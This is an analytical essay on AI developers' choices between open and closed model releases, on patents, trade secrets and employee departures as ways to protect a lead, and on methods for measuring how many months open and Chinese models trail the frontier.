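Some companies make their money from things people use with AI models, such as rented computers or advertising. These companies may gain when good models become cheap, even if rivals gain too. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year running models for its own products, and outsiders find a way to run its open model for 10% less. The company saves $2 billion a year, even if every rival saves just as much.

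A company can also benefit if others build on its designs. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that "when companies standardize on building with our stack", it becomes easier for Meta to bring new inventions into its products. The same paper suggests that open models may suit Chinese companies because of trade restrictions. This makes sense if a company cannot buy enough chips to serve customers worldwide, since those customers can run an open model on their own chips.

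Free models can take customers from companies that charge for theirs. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence that use of closed models in one marketplace varies with their price and capability relative to open ones. A company that earns little from selling access to its models has less to lose from this competition than one that depends on those sales.

The model's δ already includes recruiting, but publishing may also help after researchers are hired. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm's own research also helps it understand and use other people's. Researchers who can use outside work in this way often want to publish, and a company that forbids publishing may lose them. If so, how much a developer learns from rivals' releases depends partly on whether it publishes too, whereas the model assumes this amount is fixed.

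### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's history mostly fits the prediction that developers share less as they move to the front. It was a newcomer behind Google when it promised in 2015 to share its work. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text, then released it nine months later. In June 2020 it let people use GPT-3 only through its own computers. By March 2023, when GPT-4 put OpenAI clearly in front, its technical report didn't give the model's size, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The model behind the prediction covers only the competitive reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

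In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Sam Altman said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. That August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, two models that were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing the weights. This looks like the partial opening in the theoretical model, because OpenAI could win goodwill and users by releasing models from which its closest rivals would learn little.

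Meta has changed course more often. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week. It released Llama 2 for commercial use that July, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a long defence of open source, pointing out that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and in 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

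The model doesn't explain this retreat well. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed many users, and Meta was further behind the leaders than a year earlier. If Meta had followed the same logic as the three companies, it would have become more open. Perhaps it expected its expensive new research team to catch up soon and didn't want to give away the results. A one-round model can't represent a company that is behind now but expects to lead later.

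Meta then changed its mind again. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model by current standards (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Zuckerberg used the occasion to call for lower American barriers to open-source AI, so that it could compete better with Chinese models (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). In October Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open, a move Chen (2026) described as a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. The reversal was limited, since Meta kept back the stronger Muse Wonder, which it had unveiled earlier the same week (新浪网, *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源*, 2026).

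### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use them for almost anything, together with a paper on how it trained R1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer the year before that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology changes this fast, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. In terms of the formal model, he thought δ was large and a closed model's advantage would soon disappear.

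DeepSeek's releases also helped another Chinese developer, Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, released openly in July 2025, closely followed DeepSeek's design, and Moonshot's newest model now ranks well above DeepSeek's. The formula leaves out this loss because it compares DeepSeek only with its best rival, which was an American company. But DeepSeek and Moonshot compete for many of the same customers and engineers, so DeepSeek probably also cares how it ranks against Moonshot.

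Moonshot started with a closed chatbot and switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success. Justin Wong, one of its engineers, said that the company wanted to build a reputation, and that outsiders had adapted K2 to other hardware within a day of its release. δ represents this kind of gain. Moonshot still trails the best closed models, so its openness fits the prediction.

Alibaba's choices are harder to explain. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that the company launched its strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August 2026 and promised to publish the weights the following week. Later that month, 陈 (2026) reported in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* that Qwen had more downloads than any other open model. Alibaba was presumably getting considerable help and attention from outsiders, yet it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max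 when it launched that model on 16 November.

*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this release with Alibaba's earlier flagships. However, Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025. The company has moved back and forth between open and closed releases, often opening its smaller models and keeping the largest one closed.

Alibaba may have withheld its weights because it had come close enough to the front of the race to have something to protect. Stan reports that Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, just above the 74.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But it scored only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Moonshot did much better on that test and still publishes its weights, so Alibaba's position in the race is at best part of the reason.

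Money may be a better explanation. Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open model and undercut the developer that paid to train it. In early August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba wanted large commercial users of its next open model to share the revenue they made from it. Closing the weights is a simpler solution, because customers then have to buy access from Alibaba. The company doesn't seem to have used this to raise prices. It charges $1.50 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to Qwen4-Max and $4.50 per million returned, a quarter less than it charged overseas customers for Qwen3.8-Max.

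### Leaders that published and laggards that didn't

Google was probably the strongest AI developer in the world when its researchers published the transformer in 2017. In the model, a leader shouldn't share work like this, and rivals did build their products on it. But few people at the time thought they were in a race to AGI, and Google gained a lot from being a place where researchers could publish. The model's payoff describes what a company wants only if the company believes it is in a race.

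Anthropic, by contrast, didn't release the weights of any Claude model, even though it trailed OpenAI for its first few years. It had two reasons to stay closed that the formula leaves out. It earned income by selling access to its models, and its founders worried about what others might do with powerful ones.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that the number of open-weight models and the number of companies making them have grown faster than the closed equivalents since 2023. This is roughly what one would expect if companies that are behind release their models openly, since most newcomers start behind. But a simpler explanation doesn't involve a race. The owner of the best model loses the most by giving it away, because that model can earn the most from paying customers, while a company whose model nobody would pay much for loses little. Leaders would then keep their models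 closed even if they didn't care how far ahead of rivals they were. The cases so far don't show which explanation is right, because the companies in front also stand to earn the most from selling their models.

### China's draft export rules

Chinese developers may soon need the government's permission for some of these releases. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). The technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Until a revised list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, naming the recipient and stating the technology's purpose and expected price.

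The draft is lenient towards open source. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. For new open-source releases, the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences that would let a company publish almost as soon as it applied, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). The draft would ban the export of some technologies altogether. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence.

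| What a company does | How the draft treats it |
|---|---|
| Shares technology that is already public | Not covered |
| Makes a new open-source release of restricted technology | Needs a licence, which is automatic |
| Lets foreign customers use a restricted model through a website, an app or a software interface | Not an export |
| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic if the risk is low, for example in the company's own overseas cloud |
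| Exports a banned technology, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Forbidden |

A company that only sells access to a closed model needs no licence, so the draft favours closed services over new open releases, though only slightly if licences really are automatic. But the government would have a chance to stop a release before it happened, the only time when stopping it would do much good, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

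AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The players in Mladenovic and colleagues' game can be countries as well as companies. As long as Chinese models trail American ones, China gives American developers little by letting its companies publish. If Chinese models moved ahead, the same reasoning would favour making licences harder to get.

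Some developers can still publish under the interim registration rule. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

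## Patents and trade secrets as ways to protect a lead

A developer that doesn't want to share a method can keep it secret or patent it, which reveals the method to rivals but bars them from using it.

A patent gives much stronger protection than a trade secret against a rival that has the same idea independently, because that rival infringes the patent even if it has never read it. Trade-secret law forbids only dishonest ways of getting the secret, such as theft or breaking a promise of confidentiality. The owner has no claim against somebody who rediscovers the method or works it out by studying a product they bought legally. A secret might therefore last fifty years, or it might end next month if another researcher presents the same method at a conference.

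A company that keeps a method secret also risks someone else patenting it. Since 2011, American law has reduced this risk by letting a company keep using a method it had used commercially for at least a year before the other party applied for the patent.

### Patents arrive late

Patent offices typically publish an application 18 months after the first filing, according to *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. They usually take longer to decide whether to grant it. One of Google's American patents on the transformer, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), goes back to an application filed three weeks before Google's researchers published the design. A Canadian patent on the same invention took more than five years to be granted (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023).

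| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | Google files its first American application |
| June 2017 | Google's researchers publish their paper |
| November 2018 | The patent application becomes public |
| October 2019 | The United States grants the first patent |
| October 2023 | Canada grants its patent |
| May 2038 | The first American patents expire, 20 years after the full application |

Suppose a training method stays useful for three years, and its owner gets a US patent in month 29, as quickly as Google did. If the secret would have leaked after a year, the patent gives the owner exclusive use again for the last seven months. If the secret would never have leaked, the patent hurts the owner, because rivals can read about the method from month 18 and the owner can't sue them until month 29. A company that applies only in the United States can ask the patent office to keep the application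 private until the grant, but then it has no protection abroad.

Developers still use the transformer after nine years, which is unusual. Leads in AI are much shorter. Even GPT-4, which led for a year, lost its lead before a patent office would have published an application filed at the start of that year.

### What economists expect of a patent race

Between 1979 and 1987, several economists worked out how firms behave when only the first to make an invention gets paid. Glenn Loury's model, from 1979, treats research as partly a matter of luck. In a simplified version, each laboratory pays a cost c to enter and then has a constant chance of success, at a rate h per year. The first to succeed wins a prize V. Money that arrives later is worth less, at a discount rate r. If n laboratories enter, each can expect a profit of

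V × h / (nh + r) − c

The formula includes n because every additional laboratory makes it more likely that somebody else gets the prize. In one example, V = 100, c = 10, h = 0.5 and r = 0.2, and the prize equals the invention's full value to society.

| Laboratories | Average wait for the invention | Profit of each | Profit of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| 2 | 12 months | 31.7 | 63.3 |
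| 3 | 8 months | 19.4 | 58.2 |
| 9 | 2.7 months | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 months | −0.4 | −3.8 |

Society would do best with two laboratories. But a third can still expect a profit of 19.4, so it enters, and others follow until there are nine. The seven extra laboratories cost 70 and bring the invention forward by about nine months, which is worth only 12. Each newcomer counts its chance of winning as a gain, although most of that chance is taken from the others. Rivals may instead spend too little if the winner earns only a small part of what its invention is worth to society.

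In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz considered a race without luck, in which whoever spends the most is sure to win. Only one firm does the research, because nobody will pay to come second, but it has to spend nearly as much as the prize is worth to stop others from outbidding it.

In 1983 Stiglitz, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert and Jean Tirole asked when a company that is behind in a race gives up. Suppose company A is a month ahead of company B, they can work equally fast, and each can see what the other is doing. Whenever B speeds up, A can speed up too, so B would pay for the research and still lose. B therefore drops out immediately, even if A's lead is tiny, and A can then take its time. But B may stay in the race if it could overtake A through a lucky discovery, or before A notices that B has sped up. If finishing the work would cost B 20 and the prize is 100, B should continue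 as long as its chance of winning is above 20%.

In a 1985 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, a firm that is behind can still win the race if it values the prize more than its rival does or can do the work more cheaply. The rival then gives up even though it is closer to the finish. When Harris and Vickers added luck in 1987, the leader worked harder than the follower, and both worked harder when the gap between them was small.

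AI developers that fall behind have mostly kept going. xAI started in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, and Meta spent heavily on new researchers after Llama 4 disappointed people. So far there has been a new prize every few months and plenty of money for whoever comes second, so a company that is behind doesn't need much hope to continue. Judging by these models, some companies would stop if investors came to believe there was only one prize left and could see who was about to win it.

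### The companies in front hold few patents

Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) gives figures from the patent-data company IFI Claims for American AI patent applications in 2025. The last column uses Artificial Analysis' November 2026 ranking.

| Company | Applications | Rank of its best model |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | Outside the top three |
| Google | 671 | Third |
| Microsoft | 585 | Outside the top three |
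| OpenAI | 27 | Second |
| Anthropic | 7 | First |

DeepSeek and xAI filed no patent applications, and Alibaba filed four, according to Digital Science's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone*. Because applications take so long to become public, these numbers probably reflect what the companies were doing in 2023 and 2024.

Over several years, OpenAI has filed far fewer patents than Google or Microsoft. WIPO credits Google with 1,083 inventions in generative AI and Microsoft with 865, but found only 35 filings by OpenAI as of late 2025. Other counts of OpenAI's patents are higher, and GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* (2026) lists 140. The largest owner in the world is SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, with 2,985 inventions, nearly all of which it filed in 2023, but owning the most patents has not put it ahead in the race.

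OpenAI's patents mostly cover product features, such as ways of editing text or generating code, which secrecy can't protect because anyone who uses the product can see them. Training methods can be kept secret. If OpenAI patented one, it would have to publish the method and then somehow find out whether Google was using it inside Google's data centres. OpenAI does seem to value the patents it applies for. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reports that the company was asking for a much faster decision than usual.

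Companies were collecting patents without using them before ChatGPT was released. In 2020 Nathan Calvin and Jade Leung, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described large technology companies that filed many AI patents while also publishing their research and giving away software. The two researchers thought the patents served mainly for defence, because a company with a large collection can probably find one to countersue with if it is sued. They also warned that companies might become more aggressive.

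The leading developers have shown little sign of using patents to protect a lead. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started* (2026), by a patent lawyer, counts more than 32,000 American patents granted in the main machine-learning category in 2025, but only 53 lawsuits that year over patents in the category. Some of these lawsuits concerned uses such as detecting vaping. Most of the finished cases ended with a settlement, the plaintiff withdrawing or the court finding the patent invalid. The lawyer expects many more suits in the next few years, because that is what happened with smartphones.

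Frontier developers have recently faced patent suits from outsiders. In July 2026, the University of Tennessee's research foundation sued Anthropic over neural-network patents, according to the OECD's *University of Tennessee Sues Anthropic for AI Patent Infringement* (2026). IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026) reports that Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI at the end of August over five patents and wants royalties. Owning many patents does not deter a plaintiff that sells nothing that could infringe them. Royalties would hardly change who is ahead unless they were enormous. A court order to stop using an important method could change that, but no court has issued one against a frontier developer.

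In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI also pledges to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party doesn't bring or threaten a claim against it, help others to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". A competitor that takes OpenAI's customers arguably harms OpenAI, so this last condition could leave competitors unprotected. Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, thought the pledge might turn out to be more public relations than real commitment. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a legal analysis, compares it with the vaccine maker Moderna's pledge about its Covid-19 patents, which Moderna made less than two years before suing Pfizer. The analysis finds that the broad conditions and lack of clear dates make OpenAI's pledge hard to rely on.

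### Google's patents on the transformer

Google applied for patents on both the original transformer and the decoder-only design that GPT models use. The original has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, whereas GPT models have only a decoder. Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues' *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020) claims a method in which a network reads the input together with everything it has written so far, chooses the next token, and repeats, which is a fair description of how a chatbot writes. The application goes back to October 2017, about eight months before OpenAI released the first GPT. It is evidence against the argument some people make that Google couldn't have stopped OpenAI because it patented the wrong design.

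Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot*, a page about one of the inventors, lists six American patents that Google received for this design. The first came in January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the last in July 2025. Patent examiners often make applicants narrow their claims, so the final patents may cover less than the application did.

Google has owned patents on the basic design of its rivals' products for years, but two of those rivals have overtaken it. Google isn't known to have sued a rival over any of these patents, perhaps because it doubts that they would survive in court. It also owns part of Anthropic and rents computers to it, so suing Anthropic would damage Google's own investment.

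### What American courts let a developer patent

American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, and they have often treated software as one. A judge asks whether a patent is about an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds anything inventive. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied this test to machine learning for the first time, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show. The court held that using generic machine-learning techniques in a new setting isn't enough for a patent, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) explains. The ruling stands because the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity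 on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

The decision does little to stop frontier developers from patenting their most valuable ideas. Crowell & Moring's *First Impressions Matter* (2025) notes that the court suggested improvements to machine learning itself could still qualify. In September 2025 a panel at the US Patent and Trademark Office went further. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way of training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones, and the panel withdrew an objection that this was an abstract idea. The office later made the ruling binding on its examiners. Courts don't have to follow the office, but for now a developer with a better training method has a reasonable chance of patenting it. Anthropic's seven applications in a year suggest that it doesn't want to patent its methods.

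### What developers stopped publishing

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data, although its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had given that model's size, 175 billion weights, and described the mixture of text it was trained on. Google made a similar change more quickly. Its April 2022 paper on the language model PaLM explained the training in detail and gave the size as 540 billion weights, but its May 2023 report on PaLM 2 left the size out.

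Companies have also limited what their researchers may publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Six months is longer than most recent leads, so by the time a rival can read about a method, it no longer gives the company that developed it much of an advantage.

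Academics have less reason than companies to delay publishing. They get credit for each step they publish first, even if someone else completes the last one. A company makes most of its money once it has something to sell, and it may lose that money by publishing the earlier steps.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, including what they pay the people who label their data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) puts the average score at 37 in October 2023. It rose to 58 the following spring. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that it had fallen to 40 by December 2025.

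These averages exaggerate the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers made several questions stricter in 2025 and that four of the 13 companies were new to the index, including xAI, which scored 14. IBM, which has no model near the front of the race, came first with 95 points. The index also covers much that a rival wouldn't care about, so a developer could gain points without giving away anything useful.

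AI developers now share some information with governments or partners without revealing it to rivals. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that this private sharing is increasing and that recent laws encourage it. California, however, requires AI companies to describe their training data publicly, and xAI has argued in court that this would destroy its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the appeals court to uphold the judge's decision.

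### Employees who leave

In many places, a company can stop its engineers from taking ideas to a competitor by making them sign a non-compete agreement, which bars them from working for competitors for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them across the United States in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule and the commission later dropped its appeal. Non-competes are legal in Britain, and *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some of its staff there not to work for competitors for up to a year. After a year, much of what a researcher knew when they left will be out of date.

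In California, an employer mostly has to rely on trade-secret law. xAI sued OpenAI under it in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and dismissed a revised version for good on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) explains that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI got one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to take secrets, or that Li had revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

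In July, xAI appealed the dismissal to the Ninth Circuit (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued to scare its own employees out of leaving (Daily Journal, *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit*, 2026). If that was the aim, the suit might work even though xAI lost, because few engineers want to be named in a lawsuit.

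xAI would have faced another problem if the case had continued. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how it could have proved that OpenAI actually used a stolen secret. If somebody copies your code, you can compare the two programs. But if somebody copies your idea for choosing training data, the only trace may be that their model is slightly better.

Prosecutors won part of their case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied thousands of pages about Google's AI supercomputers while starting a company in China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government,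 but upheld the trade secret counts. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

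Ding copied the files in 2022 and 2023, more than three years before he was sentenced. His lawyers said that he never used, sold or passed on the documents (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026)), in which case the theft didn't help any rival. If they are wrong, the court was far too slow to stop a rival from benefiting. The prospect of prison may discourage other employees from stealing, but nobody can measure how many thefts it prevents.

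### Celera's gene sequences

It is hard to know what AI researchers would have done if developers had published more. The economist Heidi Williams answered a similar question about human genes in a 2013 paper. Around 2000, the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing the human genome. The public project put its results online for anyone to use. Celera let academics look at its data, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. By 2003 the public project had sequenced Celera's genes again, so the restrictions no longer mattered.

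Williams compared about 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first with genes that were public from the beginning. She counted later papers about each gene's effects on health and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test for it. Celera's genes might have been less promising to start with, so she also followed the same genes over time to see whether research picked up once they became public. Both comparisons suggested that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by around 20 to 30%. The restrictions lasted two years at most, but Celera's genes were still behind at the end of the decade.

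Patents on genes seem to have done less harm. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones and found that patents had no measurable effect on later research. This may be because patent applications make the information public, so researchers can at least read it.

The Celera result probably applies best to small laboratories and universities, which can't repeat a frontier developer's experiments and may work on something else if they don't know the results. A large rival with enough chips can look for another way to train a good model, since there may be several, whereas a given gene has only one sequence. Celera also sold access to its data, whereas OpenAI doesn't sell its training methods to Google. More importantly, Williams measured how much research people did, not who was ahead, so her study gives a reason to think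 that secrecy slows the field down but doesn't show whether it keeps the leader in front.

### Which has affected the order of developers

Patents have had no visible effect on which companies lead. Google never used its transformer patents to hold back competitors, and the companies that overtook it owned hardly any patents.

Secrecy has probably mattered more than patents, at least for a few months at a time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published little about the training and hid the full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. By January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 did about as well as o1 on many tests, though OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. Secrecy accounts for only part of this lead of about four months, because DeepSeek would have needed some of that time even if OpenAI had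 published everything.

GPT-4's much longer lead also followed a decision to publish less. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, months before ChatGPT's success led its competitors to spend more, and it had a lot of compute from Microsoft. Nobody has separated these causes, so any estimate of how much secrecy contributed to the year-long lead is a guess.

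## How far rivals trail, and how they catch up

Every model that has led Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 came from an American company. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The two gaps are similar because most leading open-weight developers are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

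Epoch AI (2026) compared open and closed models for each day from January to late May 2026 and found that open models trailed by an average of four months. It had earlier found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla also found a four-month lag, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Other testers look for the older American model that a new Chinese one matches. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the next open model to take the lead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), considers only hacking skills. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates where Moonshot's Kimi K3 stood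 on Epoch's index.

| Open-weight model | Skills tested | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |
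| Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | Between GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The lag in a single skill can change quickly. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 significantly below the newest American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October. But in December, UK AISI found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted-access Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Raschka's estimate of three months for the same Kimi model is also at the low end. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the opposite trend, with Chinese models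 up to nine months behind.

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which gives little indication of how far behind China is in time. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap for June, the smallest ever according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. These figures come from different measures, so they don't show that the gap doubled and then halved.

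### How test scores become months

To calculate a lag, you find out when the leaders first reached the follower's present score. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = D − T

where D is the date the follower's model came out and T is the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months, even though the best closed model was already at 60.

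The score usually combines many tests. CAISI treats models like students who sit the same exams, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

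The same scores can produce different lags, depending on the method. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. Its rule for when an open model has caught up with an older closed model is lenient, since the open model only has to score higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. The lag can also be estimated from the gap in points. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

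A lag also grows every day until the follower's next release. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. If no better open model had come out by late May, the lag would have passed six months.

These figures all measure how long rivals took to reach a level the leaders had already reached, but a developer planning a pause needs to know how long its rivals will take to reach its current level. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind by the first measure. But he expected Chinese developers to take 8.6 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, counting from Anthropic's announcement of it in April 2026.

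### Why a lag can look too short

Easy tests hide differences between models. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, which use problems from school competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An index based only on the mathematics tests would show almost no gap.

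CAISI has never published PortBench, so developers can't train their models on its tasks. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. This difference can arise without cheating, because a developer that concentrates on the skills in well-known tests will do better on those tests than on other work.

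How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models depends on which tests are used. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, the model was about as good as American models from two months earlier, whereas CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate of a three-to-six-month lag.

Leaders also have models they haven't released. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't release a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public until June. Counting from June instead of February makes Anthropic's rivals look three and a half months closer. Chinese developers also finish models before they release them, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs more thoroughly for safety, which could add another month to the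 true gap.

Some errors instead make open models look weaker than they are. UK AISI tested open models without trying to maximize their performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

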